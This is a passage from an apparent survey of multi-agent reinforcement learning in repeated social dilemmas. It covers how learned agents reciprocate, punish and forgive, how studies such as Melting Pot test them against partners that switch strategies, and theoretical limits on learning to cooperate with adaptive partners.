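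These fixed partners, a cooperator and a defector, came from outside training, which is rare in studies of learned reciprocity. But they can't be used to test whether an agent forgives, because neither ever defects and then returns to cooperation. One analysis also used a weak criterion, counting a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the defector than against the cooperator.

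Baker also tested whether agents could use what they had seen other players do. In a three-player version, an agent watched the other two play and then met one of them for the first time in the last round. It usually defected against a constant defector and cooperated with a constant cooperator. In a harder test, the agent built a cooperative relationship with one player, who then met a defector. The agent should afterwards have cooperated with its old partner and defected against the defector. It favoured its old partner, by up to 60 per cent in some runs, but was far from perfect. More practice against older versions of the agents improved this drastically.

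### Tit-for-tat among selfish learners

Reciprocity can also emerge without changing the rewards if agents can choose their partners. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained groups of selfish agents on a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, every agent saw every other agent's last move, chose a partner and played the game with it. Agents used separate networks to choose partners and to play the game.

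At first, nearly all the agents defected. They then learned to choose partners who had just cooperated and to exploit them. After about 5,000 episodes, the victims began to retaliate and exploitation fell. From about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and tit-for-tat was the most common strategy. With random pairing, the agents learned to defect and kept defecting.

Agents saw only their partner's last move, so they had four possible strategies: tit-for-tat, always cooperating, always defecting, and doing the opposite of that move. The experiment therefore shows that selection favours tit-for-tat over the other three, but it can't show whether agents would have found a more forgiving rule.

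During training, agents picked a move at random 5 per cent of the time, so about 2.5 per cent of moves were the opposite of what they intended. Cooperation survived, although such errors should disrupt cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. The agents' rule suggests a reason, because each agent copies its partner's last move, whoever that move was against. Suppose Ann has just defected by accident and meets Bob, who cooperated in his last game. Ann copies Bob and cooperates, while Bob copies Ann and defects, so Bob is now the one whose last move was a defection. Two tit-for-tat agents can only pass the defection back and forth, but when an agent that has just defected meets an unconditional cooperator, both cooperate and the defection is not passed on. The steady minority of unconditional cooperators in these groups may therefore account for much of the recovery from errors.

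Anastassacos and colleagues found that these cooperators also earned the most. A tit-for-tat agent that punishes a defector gets a bad record for it, so others are less likely to choose it next time. With more exploration, the groups reached cooperation sooner but cooperated less overall, and with too little they never reached it. All the partners learned in the same group, and the study did not test them with outsiders.

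The agents also knew a stranger's last move before meeting it. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, removed this advantage. When each of 30 agents remembered only what others had done to it, mutual cooperation stayed below 20 per cent. It rose above 40 per cent when both agents in a pair, not just the one that chose its partner, learned about partner choice from the game. Adding one randomly chosen observer to each game raised it above 90 per cent. Direct reciprocity alone was too slow in a large group, where an agent often met partners it knew nothing about.

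### Defecting first against strangers

Agents can learn to reciprocate without cooperating at first. In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) let 20 agents decide after every game whether to keep their partner or switch to a random new one they knew nothing about. After millions of episodes, most agents defected at the first meeting, stayed anyway, and then either played tit-for-tat or always cooperated. From the second game on, many also followed "Out-for-Tat", leaving a partner that defected and staying with one that cooperated. About 75 per cent of games ended in mutual cooperation.

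This opening, a form of hazing, reduces the reward from starting a new partnership, so an agent has less to gain by cheating one partner and moving on to the next. But it also makes cooperation drop as soon as a partner is replaced, even if every agent's memory works perfectly. An experimenter who saw only the drop might attribute it to outdated beliefs when the agent was following its usual rule for strangers.

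Opening defections are also a problem for tit-for-tat, because two agents that copy each other's last move will repeat them until one acts at random. If one agent always cooperates instead, the pair needs only one more round to reach mutual cooperation. Russell and colleagues found a mixture of tit-for-tat agents and unconditional cooperators, and here too the unconditional cooperators seem to make tit-for-tat workable.

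Mutual cooperation fell to around 60 per cent when agents were allowed a separate rule for the third game onwards, because most of them then defected in the second game as well. Russell and colleagues leave open whether these longer rules would be more robust to errors. Their agents constantly met new partners, but always from the population they had trained in.

More partners can also mean less reciprocity. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 deep Q-learning agents on networks and paired each at random with its neighbours. Densely connected networks mostly ended in mutual defection. Son and colleagues explain this through the discount factor, γ. With their payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is the best choice only if γ is above 0.2. An agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy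 twice in a row. This has much the same effect as lowering γ, because the partner it cheats now is probably not the one it plays next.

### How Q-learners punish, compared with people

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with simple Q-learning algorithms in 12 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms store their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, so anyone can look up what they would do after each outcome. In the main comparison, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all 12 versions, and significantly more in eight. Algorithms that explored much more did slightly better than people in two of the versions most favourable to cooperation.

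People and algorithms also punished differently. Where cooperation was common, people mostly used tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Pairs of algorithms that trained only with each other rarely learned grim trigger. Many learned win-stay, lose-shift, which can restore cooperation after an error. Others learned a strange rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the last round. Two players using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

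When ten algorithms trained together and changed partners after each game, the win-shift, lose-shift strategy disappeared. Grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy, and cooperation stayed below 10 per cent except where it was most rewarding. Meeting more partners in training therefore made the algorithms less forgiving. Training also took longer in the larger groups, which may account for some of the difference.

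Kasberger and colleagues did not test the finished strategies with forced errors or outside partners, and they name noise as a subject for later work. But in one version, the algorithms never stopped exploring and chose at random at least 5 per cent of the time. Win-shift, lose-shift became less common, while win-stay, lose-shift and unconditional cooperation became more common. Learning with errors seems to favour rules that can recover from them.

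### A rule or a habit

An agent that cooperates with its training partners, and has occasionally retaliated against them, may have learned the general rule "copy the last move" or only a routine that looks the same with those partners. In the tables in Kasberger and colleagues' study, some algorithms had learned the full grim trigger rule but always defected, because they had started outside mutual cooperation and the rule never led them into it. Others cooperated in every situation except after mutual defection, which never occurred with a cooperative partner. In both cases, anyone who watched only the training pair would have misidentified the rule.

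Win-shift, lose-shift comes close to a pure habit. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 48 points, mutual defection gives each 25, and one-sided defection gives the defector 50 and the victim 12. Two win-shift, lose-shift players then average 36.5 points per round. When one of them plays with a tit-for-tat player instead, the pair soon falls into a three-round cycle in which the win-shift, lose-shift player cooperates alone, then defects alone, and then both defect. Each player averages 29 points, and they never cooperate in the same round again. This happens without an error by either player, because the routine needs a partner with the same routine.

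What an agent can observe partly determines whether it learns a general rule for reciprocating or separate responses to particular partners. In Son and colleagues' experiments with partner selection, some agents saw only their opponent's last move, while others also saw its identity number. Mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent among agents that saw identities. They argue that defectors gained an advantage because each only had to learn to exploit one chosen victim, while cooperators had to learn to retaliate against many separate opponents. The disadvantage mostly disappeared when agents could see five or ten past moves. An agent that has learned to retaliate against number 13 can't apply that lesson to a new partner with an unfamiliar number, whereas an agent that sees only moves will treat the new partner like any other.

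Forced errors can tell the rules apart, if the experimenter chooses them well. Suppose a scripted partner cooperates for a while, defects in one round or in two rounds in a row, and then cooperates for good. The ego agent's next three moves after the first defection would be:

| Ego agent's rule | Partner defects once | Partner defects twice |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C, C, C | C, C, C |
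| Tit-for-tat | D, C, C | D, D, C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, D, D | D, C, C |
| Grim trigger | D, D, D | D, D, D |

If a scripted partner defects once and then resumes cooperating, win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger both keep defecting. The first does so because exploiting a cooperator earns a high reward, and the second because it never returns to cooperation after a defection. A second defection distinguishes them, since only win-stay, lose-shift then switches back to cooperation. The experimenter should also force the ego agent to defect once while it plays a copy of itself, because two agents that each pass the scripted test may still take turns retaliating, as two tit-for-tat players do.

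Kasberger and colleagues cite a similar case among pricing algorithms, in simulations where Q-learners kept prices high together. After a deviation, prices fell and then gradually rose again, so the agents both punished and forgave. The tests of deep reinforcement learning agents described above include no equivalent.

The timing of the forced error also matters for an agent that remembers more than the last move. Tit-for-tat uses only the last move, so it responds the same way after five rounds of cooperation as after 500. A recurrent policy might retaliate immediately against a defection early in the game but ignore the same defection later, so the experimenter should test both early and late errors.

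## Partners who switch between cooperation and defection

If a partner in a social dilemma switches to defection and keeps defecting, an agent is right to stop cooperating, so a fall in cooperation after a switch is not necessarily a failure. The agent fails if it keeps cooperating for a long time while the partner exploits it, or if it keeps defecting once the partner is willing to cooperate again.

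The second failure is harder to observe because a partner that plays tit-for-tat defects for as long as the ego agent does, so it looks the same as one that always defects. An experimenter can tell them apart by copying the game at that point, making the ego agent cooperate in the copy, and checking whether the partner then cooperates too.

### Three partners in Melting Pot

Agapiou and colleagues test agents in ten scenarios of "Prisoners Dilemma in the matrix: Repeated", the two-player version of their grid-world prisoner's dilemma. In scenario 7, the partner cooperates for a while and then switches to defection regardless of what the ego agent does. In scenario 8, the partner defects until the ego agent punishes it by defecting too, and then plays tit-for-tat. Scenario 9 is the same except that the partner's tit-for-tat is noisy.

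Agapiou and colleagues recommend tit-for-tat or grim reciprocity for scenario 7. For scenario 8, they recommend punishing the partner and then cooperating once it cooperates consistently, and for scenario 9 they recommend the same with more forgiveness. The table shows what four simple rules would earn over 50 encounters, using the basic payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and assuming the partner in scenario 7 cooperates 20 times before it changes. The last rule is to cooperate until the partner defects, punish it once, and then cooperate twice. If the partner is still defecting on the second of those two encounters, the rule is to defect from then on.

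| Ego agent's rule | Partner cooperates, then defects | Partner defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 130 | 50 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 89 | 49 | 49 |
| Punish once, then try cooperating | 87 | 142 | 47 |

Tit-for-tat does badly in scenario 8. Its retaliation in the second encounter makes the partner switch to tit-for-tat, and both players then keep defecting. (If the partner began its tit-for-tat phase by cooperating, they would take turns defecting instead.) Waiting for the partner to cooperate consistently has the same problem.

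The ego agent therefore has to cooperate first. Compared with tit-for-tat, the last rule loses 2 points if the partner always defects and gains 93 if the partner has reformed, so trying to cooperate is worthwhile if the chance that the partner has reformed is above about 2 per cent.

Scenario 9 also requires the agent to punish the partner's defections at the start but forgive an isolated one later. Suppose the reformed partner defects once by accident. If the agent keeps cooperating, it earns 0, 3, 3 and 3 over four encounters, or 9 in all. If it retaliates once and then cooperates, it earns 0, 5, 0 and 3, or 8. Early and late defections look similar, so to choose correctly the agent has to remember whether the partner has already reformed.

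Always defecting earns the most in scenario 7 because the ego agent can't make that partner keep cooperating. The ego agent isn't told this in advance, and the same opening moves could come from a grim reciprocator, which never cooperates again after a defection. But an agent that has learned only to defect will still get an excellent score in this scenario.

### Agents that probably never cooperated

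Agapiou and colleagues trained three kinds of recurrent agent for a billion steps each, with three runs per kind. In this game, each run trained five agents together and drew two of them for each episode. The training software cut episodes into sequences of 100 steps. If encounters come about every 20 steps, a sequence covers only about five, so training does little to directly teach the network to remember anything older.

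*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the returns by scenario for two agents trained by reinforcement learning. One is OPRE, a Melting Pot agent designed to choose among learned responses to other players. The other, which Cross and colleagues trained themselves, uses PPO, a standard algorithm.

| Partner | OPRE | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 102.5 | 40.0 |
| Always defects | 34.5 | 9.1 |
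| Grim reciprocator | 36.3 | 13.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 37.4 | 15.4 |
| Noisy tit-for-tat | 47.8 | 17.3 |
| Cooperates, then defects (scenario 7) | 38.3 | 8.8 |
| Defects until punished, then tit-for-tat (8) | 38.7 | 8.1 |
| Defects until punished, then noisy tit-for-tat (9) | 46.7 | 15.1 |

These returns suggest that OPRE defected almost all the time. Tit-for-tat partners and grim reciprocators cooperate with a cooperating agent, just as an unconditional cooperator does, so OPRE should have earned about the same with all three if it had cooperated. But it earned 102.5 with the unconditional cooperator and only 37.4 and 36.3 with the other two, close to its 34.5 with the constant defector. The PPO agent's returns are much lower but follow a similar pattern.

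OPRE's return of 38.3 in scenario 7 was the highest of the six agents that Cross and colleagues compared, but OPRE probably wasn't cooperating before its partner changed. Its return was only 3.8 points higher than with the constant defector, whereas its return with the constant cooperator was 68 points higher than with the defector. If OPRE defected throughout and encounters came at a similar rate in all three cases, the partner cooperated in only about one in 18 encounters before it changed. That would leave any agent very little time to establish cooperation.

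In scenario 8, OPRE probably punished the partner immediately by defecting as usual, then never tried to cooperate. To estimate what it missed, suppose both players hold six of one resource and one of the other at each encounter. Mutual cooperation then gives each player 2.84 points, about twice the 1.41 from mutual defection. An agent that restored cooperation early should therefore score nearly 70 points, compared with OPRE's 38.7. Cross and colleagues' language-model agent, which they describe as punishing and then forgiving, scored 42.1.

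OPRE earned about 10 points more with noisy tit-for-tat than with the exact version, and 8 more in scenario 9 than in scenario 8. This is odd because Agapiou and colleagues mention only accidental defections, which should not help an agent that always defects. The noisy partners probably also cooperated by accident, which gave OPRE a chance to exploit them. Its higher return in scenario 9 is therefore not evidence of forgiveness.

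Short-sightedness probably does not explain the constant defection. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, an agent facing a tit-for-tat partner that is about to defect still does better to restore cooperation, unless encounters are more than about 109 steps apart. A more likely cause is that the agents trained only with one another. If all five learned to defect, none of them met a partner that rewarded cooperation. Cross and colleagues note that an agent can earn high rewards in this game by following a fixed rule, such as always defecting, without identifying its partner. They also suggest that OPRE collected resources more efficiently than their language-model agent.

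Agapiou and colleagues also trained "prosocial" agents, which shared their rewards during training. These did best on average in the prisoner's dilemma games, but that average doesn't show whether an agent stopped cooperating promptly after a switch or only after many losses. The learning curves for individual scenarios don't show this either, because they plot the reward for whole episodes. An experimenter would need both players' choices at each encounter. A partner that cooperates, defects for a while and then cooperates again would also help, but none of the ten scenarios includes one.

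### When the partner turns hostile in other games

The suite's other repeated matrix games also have partners that change, but the right response varies. In Chicken, each player chooses "hawk" or "dove". Two doves get 3 points each and two hawks get nothing, while a hawk that meets a dove gets 5 and the dove gets 2. One partner plays dove for a while and then hawk. The ego agent should play hawk first and switch to dove when the partner switches to hawk, since 2 points are better than none. A reciprocator would answer hawk with hawk, leaving both players with nothing.

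Chicken also has partners that play hawk until punished and then switch to tit-for-tat, with and without noise. The ego agent has to give up 2 points to punish such a partner, but the two can then take turns playing hawk, which averages 3.5 points each.

In Stag Hunt, two players who both choose "stag" get 4 points each. A player who chooses "hare" always gets 2, and one who chooses stag alone gets nothing. One partner switches from stag to hare, and the ego agent should do the same. Two others play hare until the ego agent "punishes" them by playing hare too. This doesn't lower their scores, and they change only because they are scripted to. These scenarios therefore test whether an agent can discover a rule rather than whether it can deter a selfish partner.

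In two coordination games, some partners switch to another option after several encounters, and the ego agent should match them. In Bach or Stravinsky, where the players prefer different meeting points, some partners switch between the two options after every encounter or every three encounters.

The repeated rock-paper-scissors game is purely competitive, but its switches do the most harm to an agent that is slow to revise its beliefs. An opponent that starts with rock may switch to scissors, which beats the paper a well-adapted agent would be playing. OPRE averaged 0.0 in both scenarios with this kind of switch. It also averaged only 0.2 against an opponent that always played rock, so the switch was not the main reason for its low scores.

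*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six Melting Pot games, including the prisoner's dilemma, training on five and testing on the sixth. A poor result could therefore come from the unfamiliar game as well as from the partner.

### Estimating how cooperative an opponent is

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, built an agent specifically to follow such changes. It estimates how cooperative its opponent is and then plays slightly more cooperatively than that. To give it a range of behaviour, they trained a cooperative policy π_c and a defecting policy π_d and mixed them:

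π_w = w·π_c + (1 − w)·π_d

At each step, the mixed policy follows the cooperative policy with probability w, called the cooperation degree, and the defecting policy otherwise. A recurrent network estimates the opponent's cooperation degree from recent images of the game. Wang and colleagues trained this network only on fully cooperative and fully defecting opponents, but its output also rose almost linearly with the cooperation degree of mixed opponents.

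They tested the agent in two games. In Fruit Gathering, the apple-collecting game described earlier, a player defects by firing its beam frequently. In Apple-Pear, one player prefers apples and the other prefers pears. Each player gets 1 point for its favourite fruit and 0.5 for the other kind, and loses 0.01 with each step. A cooperative player leaves the other player's favourite fruit alone.

When two copies of the agent played each other, they reached full cooperation even if both began by defecting. Two tit-for-tat players that started this way would have kept defecting. The difference is probably because each agent plays slightly more cooperatively than it estimates its partner to be, and the partner responds by cooperating more.

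In the switching tests, the opponent changed between full cooperation and full defection every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 100 to 500 steps in Fruit Gathering. The agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator would have, and the two players together earned more than they would have if the agent had always defected. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent avoids exploitation by defectors and still cooperates with cooperators.

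This comparison is too easy to pass. Suppose an opponent in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma cooperates half the time, on a schedule that the ego agent can't influence:

| Ego agent's rule | Its own reward per round | Joint reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Always defect | 3 | 3.5 |
| Match the opponent perfectly | 2 | 4 |
| Choose at random | 2.25 | 4.5 |

An agent that matches its opponent perfectly passes both tests, but an agent that ignores its opponent and chooses at random passes them by a larger margin. To show that the estimate helps, Wang and colleagues would need to compare their agent with one that is equally cooperative on average but does not react to its opponent.

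The agent's estimate became less accurate when the opponent switched more often. The opponent could switch again before the agent had detected the previous change and adjusted. In Fruit Gathering, the network takes the last 50 states of the game as input, and at each step the agent moves its running estimate only 2 per cent of the way towards the network's latest output. Suppose the output changes only when all 50 states come from the opponent's new policy. If the opponent switches every 100 steps, the running estimate has 50 steps left to adjust and moves about 64 per cent of the way to the new output. With 500 steps between switches, it adjusts almost completely.

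In the worst case, the agent is a full period behind, so it cooperates with a defector and defects against a cooperator. With the payoffs in the table, it would then average 2.5 points per round, more than the 2 points for matching perfectly, so an experimenter cannot tell from the reward alone whether an agent is following its opponent. The experimenter should separately measure how long the agent takes to stop cooperating after the opponent defects and how long it takes to start again after the opponent cooperates.

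Quick adaptation can also leave an agent open to exploitation. When Weis and colleagues trained an agent against a partner whose weights were fixed but whose behavior adapted within each episode, the agent learned to exploit that adaptation to take a larger share of the reward.

### Punishing a partner and then trying again

A partner that learns from its rewards can show whether punishment persuades it to cooperate, which a partner that switches on a schedule cannot. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta et al., 2026) tests an agent with such a learning partner in repeated two-player games. The agent learns a cooperative and a defecting policy without seeing its partner's rewards. It estimates how good an outcome is for the partner from the reward it would itself expect in the partner's position. The cooperative policy adds this estimate to the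 agent's own expected reward, and the defecting policy subtracts it.

The agent decides when to punish in much the same way as Lerer and Peysakhovich's amTFT, but its running total G measures what the partner's behaviour has cost it, not what the partner has gained:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + δ_t)

Here δ_t is the value the agent would expect with a cooperative partner minus the value it gets with the partner's actual action. When G passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed K steps.

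Because G cannot fall below zero, a partner cannot build up credit for later defections by cooperating. Suppose each defection adds 3 to G and the threshold is 5. Two defections in a row then trigger punishment, whether they follow ten rounds of cooperation or 1,000. The agent therefore reacts faster than one that averages its rewards over the whole game. It also tries cooperating again after every punishment, as the partner in scenario 8 requires. A constant defector could exploit this, but with K = 10 it could do so in only two of every 12 rounds.

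The partner was a PPO agent that kept learning. Two PPO agents playing together ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, with a joint reward of 2 per round. With Morri and colleagues' agent, the joint reward rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, whether the agent learned its policies beforehand or during play. A version that always cooperated earned only 0.7 per round, while its PPO partner earned 3.7. Lasting cooperation therefore depended on the agent being able to stop cooperating. By the end of training, the agent spent nearly all its time in its cooperative mode.

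Punishment worked less well in a small version of Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. Two PPO agents earned a joint reward of 14, compared with 16 when a PPO agent played with the punishing agent and 18 when it played with the version that always cooperated, although the error ranges overlap. The punishing agent tried to zap its partner far more often than agents trained together did. A successful zap takes the partner out of play for five rounds, so punishment also delays the cleaning that both players need.

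## Partners who go on learning

When a partner switches on a schedule, the ego agent's actions have no effect on which policy the partner switches to. A learning partner also changes, but its next policy depends partly on how the ego agent has been acting. The ego agent's return is still V(π, σ), but changing π now alters both the return directly and the σ that the ego agent will face later. An agent that treats its partner's learning as an outside disturbance may adapt to changes in σ without accounting for its own influence on them.

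*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) uses a game in which both players get 2 points if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a pair has chosen B for 100 rounds and the partner learns by fictitious play, which means it counts the ego agent's past actions and plays the best response to their overall frequencies. The best response to B is B, so an ego agent that takes its partner's policy as given will keep choosing B and getting 1 point a round, although both players would get 2 if they chose A.

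If the ego agent plays A instead, the partner will follow after 51 rounds, when A makes up more than a third of the ego agent's past actions. The ego agent loses 1 point in each of those rounds and gains 1 in every later round, so switching raises its total score if more than 102 rounds remain. Similarly, the PPO partner of Morri and colleagues' punishing agent learned to cooperate because the agent's behaviour had made defection unprofitable.

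### Regret when the partner responds

External regret, a common measure, compares the ego agent's payoff with what the best single action would have earned against the same partner actions. It leaves out how the partner would have responded to that action. Suppose the ego agent cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner for 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and earns 300 points. Defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so its external regret is 200. But if the ego agent had defected throughout, the partner would have defected from the second round on, and the ego agent would have earned only 104.

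Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use adaptive regret instead:

adaptive regret = max over e of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

Here V is the long-run average payoff per round, φ is the partner's whole strategy, including how it responds to the ego agent, and e ranges over a set of alternative strategies. In the comparison, the partner responds to e from the first round. With the tit-for-tat partner, always cooperating averages 3 and always defecting averages 1, so an agent that cooperates has no adaptive regret relative to these two alternatives.

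Some partners make adaptive regret unavoidable. In the following game, the table gives the payoff to the ego agent:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ego agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays 1 as long as the ego agent does, but switches permanently to 3 if the ego agent ever plays 2. Another plays 2 as long as the ego agent does, but switches permanently to 3 if the ego agent ever plays 1. An ego agent that knew which partner it had would average 2 points per round.

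If the ego agent doesn't know which partner it has, its first action decides the outcome. Suppose it starts with action 1 with probability p and sticks to its first action if that turns out to be right. It then averages 1 + p with one partner and 2 − p with the other. Both averages are 3/2 when p is 1/2, and any other p lowers one of them, so no strategy can guarantee more than 3/2 with both partners. A better memory would not help, because the agent has to choose its first action before it has seen the partner do anything.

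### A partner that takes longer and longer to change

These grim-trigger partners never forgive, so Loftin and Oliehoek also consider "flexible" partners, which many existing guarantees require. With a flexible partner, the ego agent can try any of its alternatives for some fixed number of rounds and get a good estimate of that alternative's long-run payoff, whatever has happened before.

Fictitious play does not meet this condition. Suppose that in the game above, the ego agent plays action 1 for n rounds and then changes to action 2. The partner keeps playing 1 until it has seen action 2 more often than action 1, which takes n + 1 rounds. The ego agent earns nothing in those rounds and 2 points per round afterwards. If it tries action 2 for only n/2 rounds, it measures an average reward of 0, although the long-run average is 2. It sees a reward only if the trial lasts longer than n + 1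 rounds, so no fixed trial length is enough for every n. The delay is similar to that of an ego agent that rules out switches, but here the partner is the one that adapts slowly.

Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a weaker condition. A partner is open-ended if each alternative e has a long-run average reward μₑ that the ego agent will get by following e from now on, whatever the history. Early mistakes can lose a lot of reward, but their effects are never permanent. Partners that use fictitious play are open-ended in fully cooperative games when the alternatives are fixed actions, but the grim-trigger partners are not open-ended.

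Even open-ended partners can defeat any learning algorithm. Loftin and Oliehoek prove this for a game in which each player has N actions and the ego agent gets 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. For any N of at least 3, any algorithm, and any δ between 0 and (N − 2)/N, there is an open-ended partner with which

adaptive regret ≥ ½ ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

The number δ can be as small as one likes. As it approaches zero, the bound approaches ½ × (1/3)², or about 0.056 points per round, for N = 3, and ½ × 0.8², or 0.32 points, for N = 10. As the number of actions grows, the bound approaches half a point, in a game where perfect coordination earns 1. An earlier line of the proof gives higher figures, 0.083 for N = 3 and 0.356 for N = 10.

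The proof uses a partner designed to exploit the particular algorithm. If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, the partner acts at random until the ego agent has almost certainly settled. From then on, the partner reliably matches only the action the ego agent was least likely to choose, and acts at random otherwise. With ten actions, always playing the matched action would earn 1 point per round, but an ego agent that has settled on another earns 0.1 on average. Its regret is at least 0.8 − δ.

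Other algorithms never stop trying different actions. Against these, the partner predicts how long the ego agent will keep its current action, plays at random for that long, and then starts to match it. The ego agent nearly always switches before the matching begins. It would have earned 1 point per round in the long run by sticking to any action, so with ten actions its regret is at least 0.9 − δ. The theorem's lower bound also covers algorithms that might either settle on one action or explore forever.

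### What the theorem leaves open

The result concerns the worst possible partner, designed with complete knowledge of the ego agent's algorithm. It doesn't imply that ordinary learning partners cause regret, or that any single partner causes regret for every algorithm. The theorem also assumes an infinitely long game in which only the long-run average counts, so it doesn't predict what will happen in a 400-step game of Overcooked. The partner's predictions may be impossible to compute for algorithms that might either settle or explore forever. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could avoid regret with every computable open-ended partner.

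They propose two assumptions about the partner that might rule out the troublesome cases. One is that the partner adopts a complicated strategy only if it expects to earn more than with a simpler one. A partner certain that the ego agent will always play 1 has no reason to add a grim trigger, because playing 1 earns just as much. But if it thinks the ego agent is equally likely to stick to 1 or to 2, it has reason to adapt.

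The other assumption is that players form a cognitive hierarchy. Level-0 players follow fixed strategies, level-1 players adapt to fixed strategies, and higher-level players reason about players who adapt. A partner at a low level could still be a capable learner, but its strategy would have to make sense against at least one plausible opponent. Loftin and Oliehoek did not prove that an algorithm can avoid regret under either assumption.

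Loftin and colleagues later found that two other reasonable conditions are not enough for cooperation at a first meeting. They assumed that every member of a population keeps its external regret low with any partner, and that any two members do about as well together as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both of them. Even then, members may recognise each other by an arbitrary series of opening moves and fall back on a defensive strategy when a newcomer gets the moves wrong.

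A newcomer that has watched members play together can do much better. It imitates a member until a good joint pattern is established, then keeps playing its own part of that pattern. A partner with low external regret will keep to the pattern or move to something better. This takes far fewer observations than learning to imitate a member for the whole game, where the number needed can grow exponentially with the game's length.

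These conditions are less useful in a social dilemma. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a population that always defects satisfies both.

### Correcting for small drift

Better guarantees are possible if the partner changes slowly. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies two agents that share a reward over T episodes. The partner's policy changes between episodes by at most a constant times T^(−α). The paper's algorithms keep the ego agent's total regret to the order of T^max(1 − 3α/7, 1/4), so for any α above zero, its regret per episode shrinks towards zero as T grows. For T = 10,000, the bound on regret per episode is a constant times 0.14 if α is 0.5, and a constant times 0.019 if α is 1.

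When α = 0, the partner may change by a fixed amount in every episode, no matter how many episodes there are. Radanovic and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can then make regret per episode approach zero, if a standard problem in learning theory is as hard as researchers believe.

Both algorithms rely on recent episodes. The simpler one restarts its learning at regular intervals. This can change the ego agent's policy abruptly, and a partner may respond badly. The other combines results from recent windows of different lengths so that the ego agent's policy changes gradually. Both make the strong assumption that the ego agent knows the rules of the game and sees its partner's complete policy after each episode.

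Radanovic and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of regret is less useful when the partner adapts to the ego agent. It compares the ego agent with a fixed policy facing the same sequence of partner policies, but the partner might have responded to a different ego agent with a different sequence. They prove that low regret still guarantees a certain fraction of the best joint return in games where a poor partner policy can do only limited harm.

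*Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, from October 2026, instead corrects a trained policy for a known change in another agent. Let θ stand for the ego agent's weights and κ for a number that describes the other agent's behaviour. The correction is

θ_new ≈ θ_old + S(κ_new − κ_old), with S = −H⁻¹M

At a locally best policy, small changes in the weights θ do not raise the return, so the return's slope with respect to θ is zero. H measures how that slope changes with the weights, and M measures how it changes with the other agent's behaviour. S is the adjustment that keeps the slope at zero.

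For example, suppose there is a single weight θ and the return is −(θ − κ²)², so the best weight is κ². At κ = 0.5, the best weight is 0.25 and S is 1. If κ rises to 0.6, the correction gives 0.35, close to the true best weight of 0.36. If κ rises to 1, the correction gives 0.75, but the best weight is 1.

The main test was a pursuit game on a 20 × 20 grid, where the ego agent controlled two attackers and the other agent was a defender. The defender mixed two fixed policies, and κ was the share of one of them. Across six changes in κ, each between 0.2 and 0.6 in size, the corrected policy had an initial return 0.21 to 0.66 higher than the uncorrected one. This advantage lasted through further training in several cases and narrowed in others. The test shows faster adaptation, but it doesn't show better cooperation because the defender was an opponent.

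The method needs a policy that is already locally best, the old and new values of κ, and a model of how the other agent's behaviour affects the game. It also needs the best policy to change smoothly with κ, a condition that often fails in coordination games. In the game where a match on A scores 2 points and a match on B scores 1, for example, the best response is A until the partner's share of A falls below one third, when it jumps to B. If the partner drifts from playing A 90 per cent of the time to playing it 10 per cent of the time, a calculation made at 90 per cent does not predict the jump.

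The correction also treats the change in κ as given. If the partner is learning, the corrected policy will alter what the partner learns next, and κ will change again. Repeating the correction could keep the ego agent closely adapted to its partner, but the ego agent would still not account for how its own actions affect what the partner learns.

### Exploration in a shared network

Learning agents also take random actions to explore, and their partners learn from those actions. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) studied 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid. Each agent repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and saw only their last moves and its own. Each player received a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 1 + D and the cooperator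 received −D. All the agents shared one Q-network, which estimates the long-run value of each action, so every update to one agent also changed all its partners.

A temperature parameter controlled how much the agents explored. When one action's estimated value is 0.1 higher than the other's, an agent chooses it 73 per cent of the time at temperature 0.1 and 62 per cent at temperature 0.2. The temperature fell steadily over 95,000 training steps, and Weng and Lee summarise each schedule by B, the average temperature over the first half of the decline. After training, they stopped all learning and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps at temperature 0.1. Each condition had 30 training runs.

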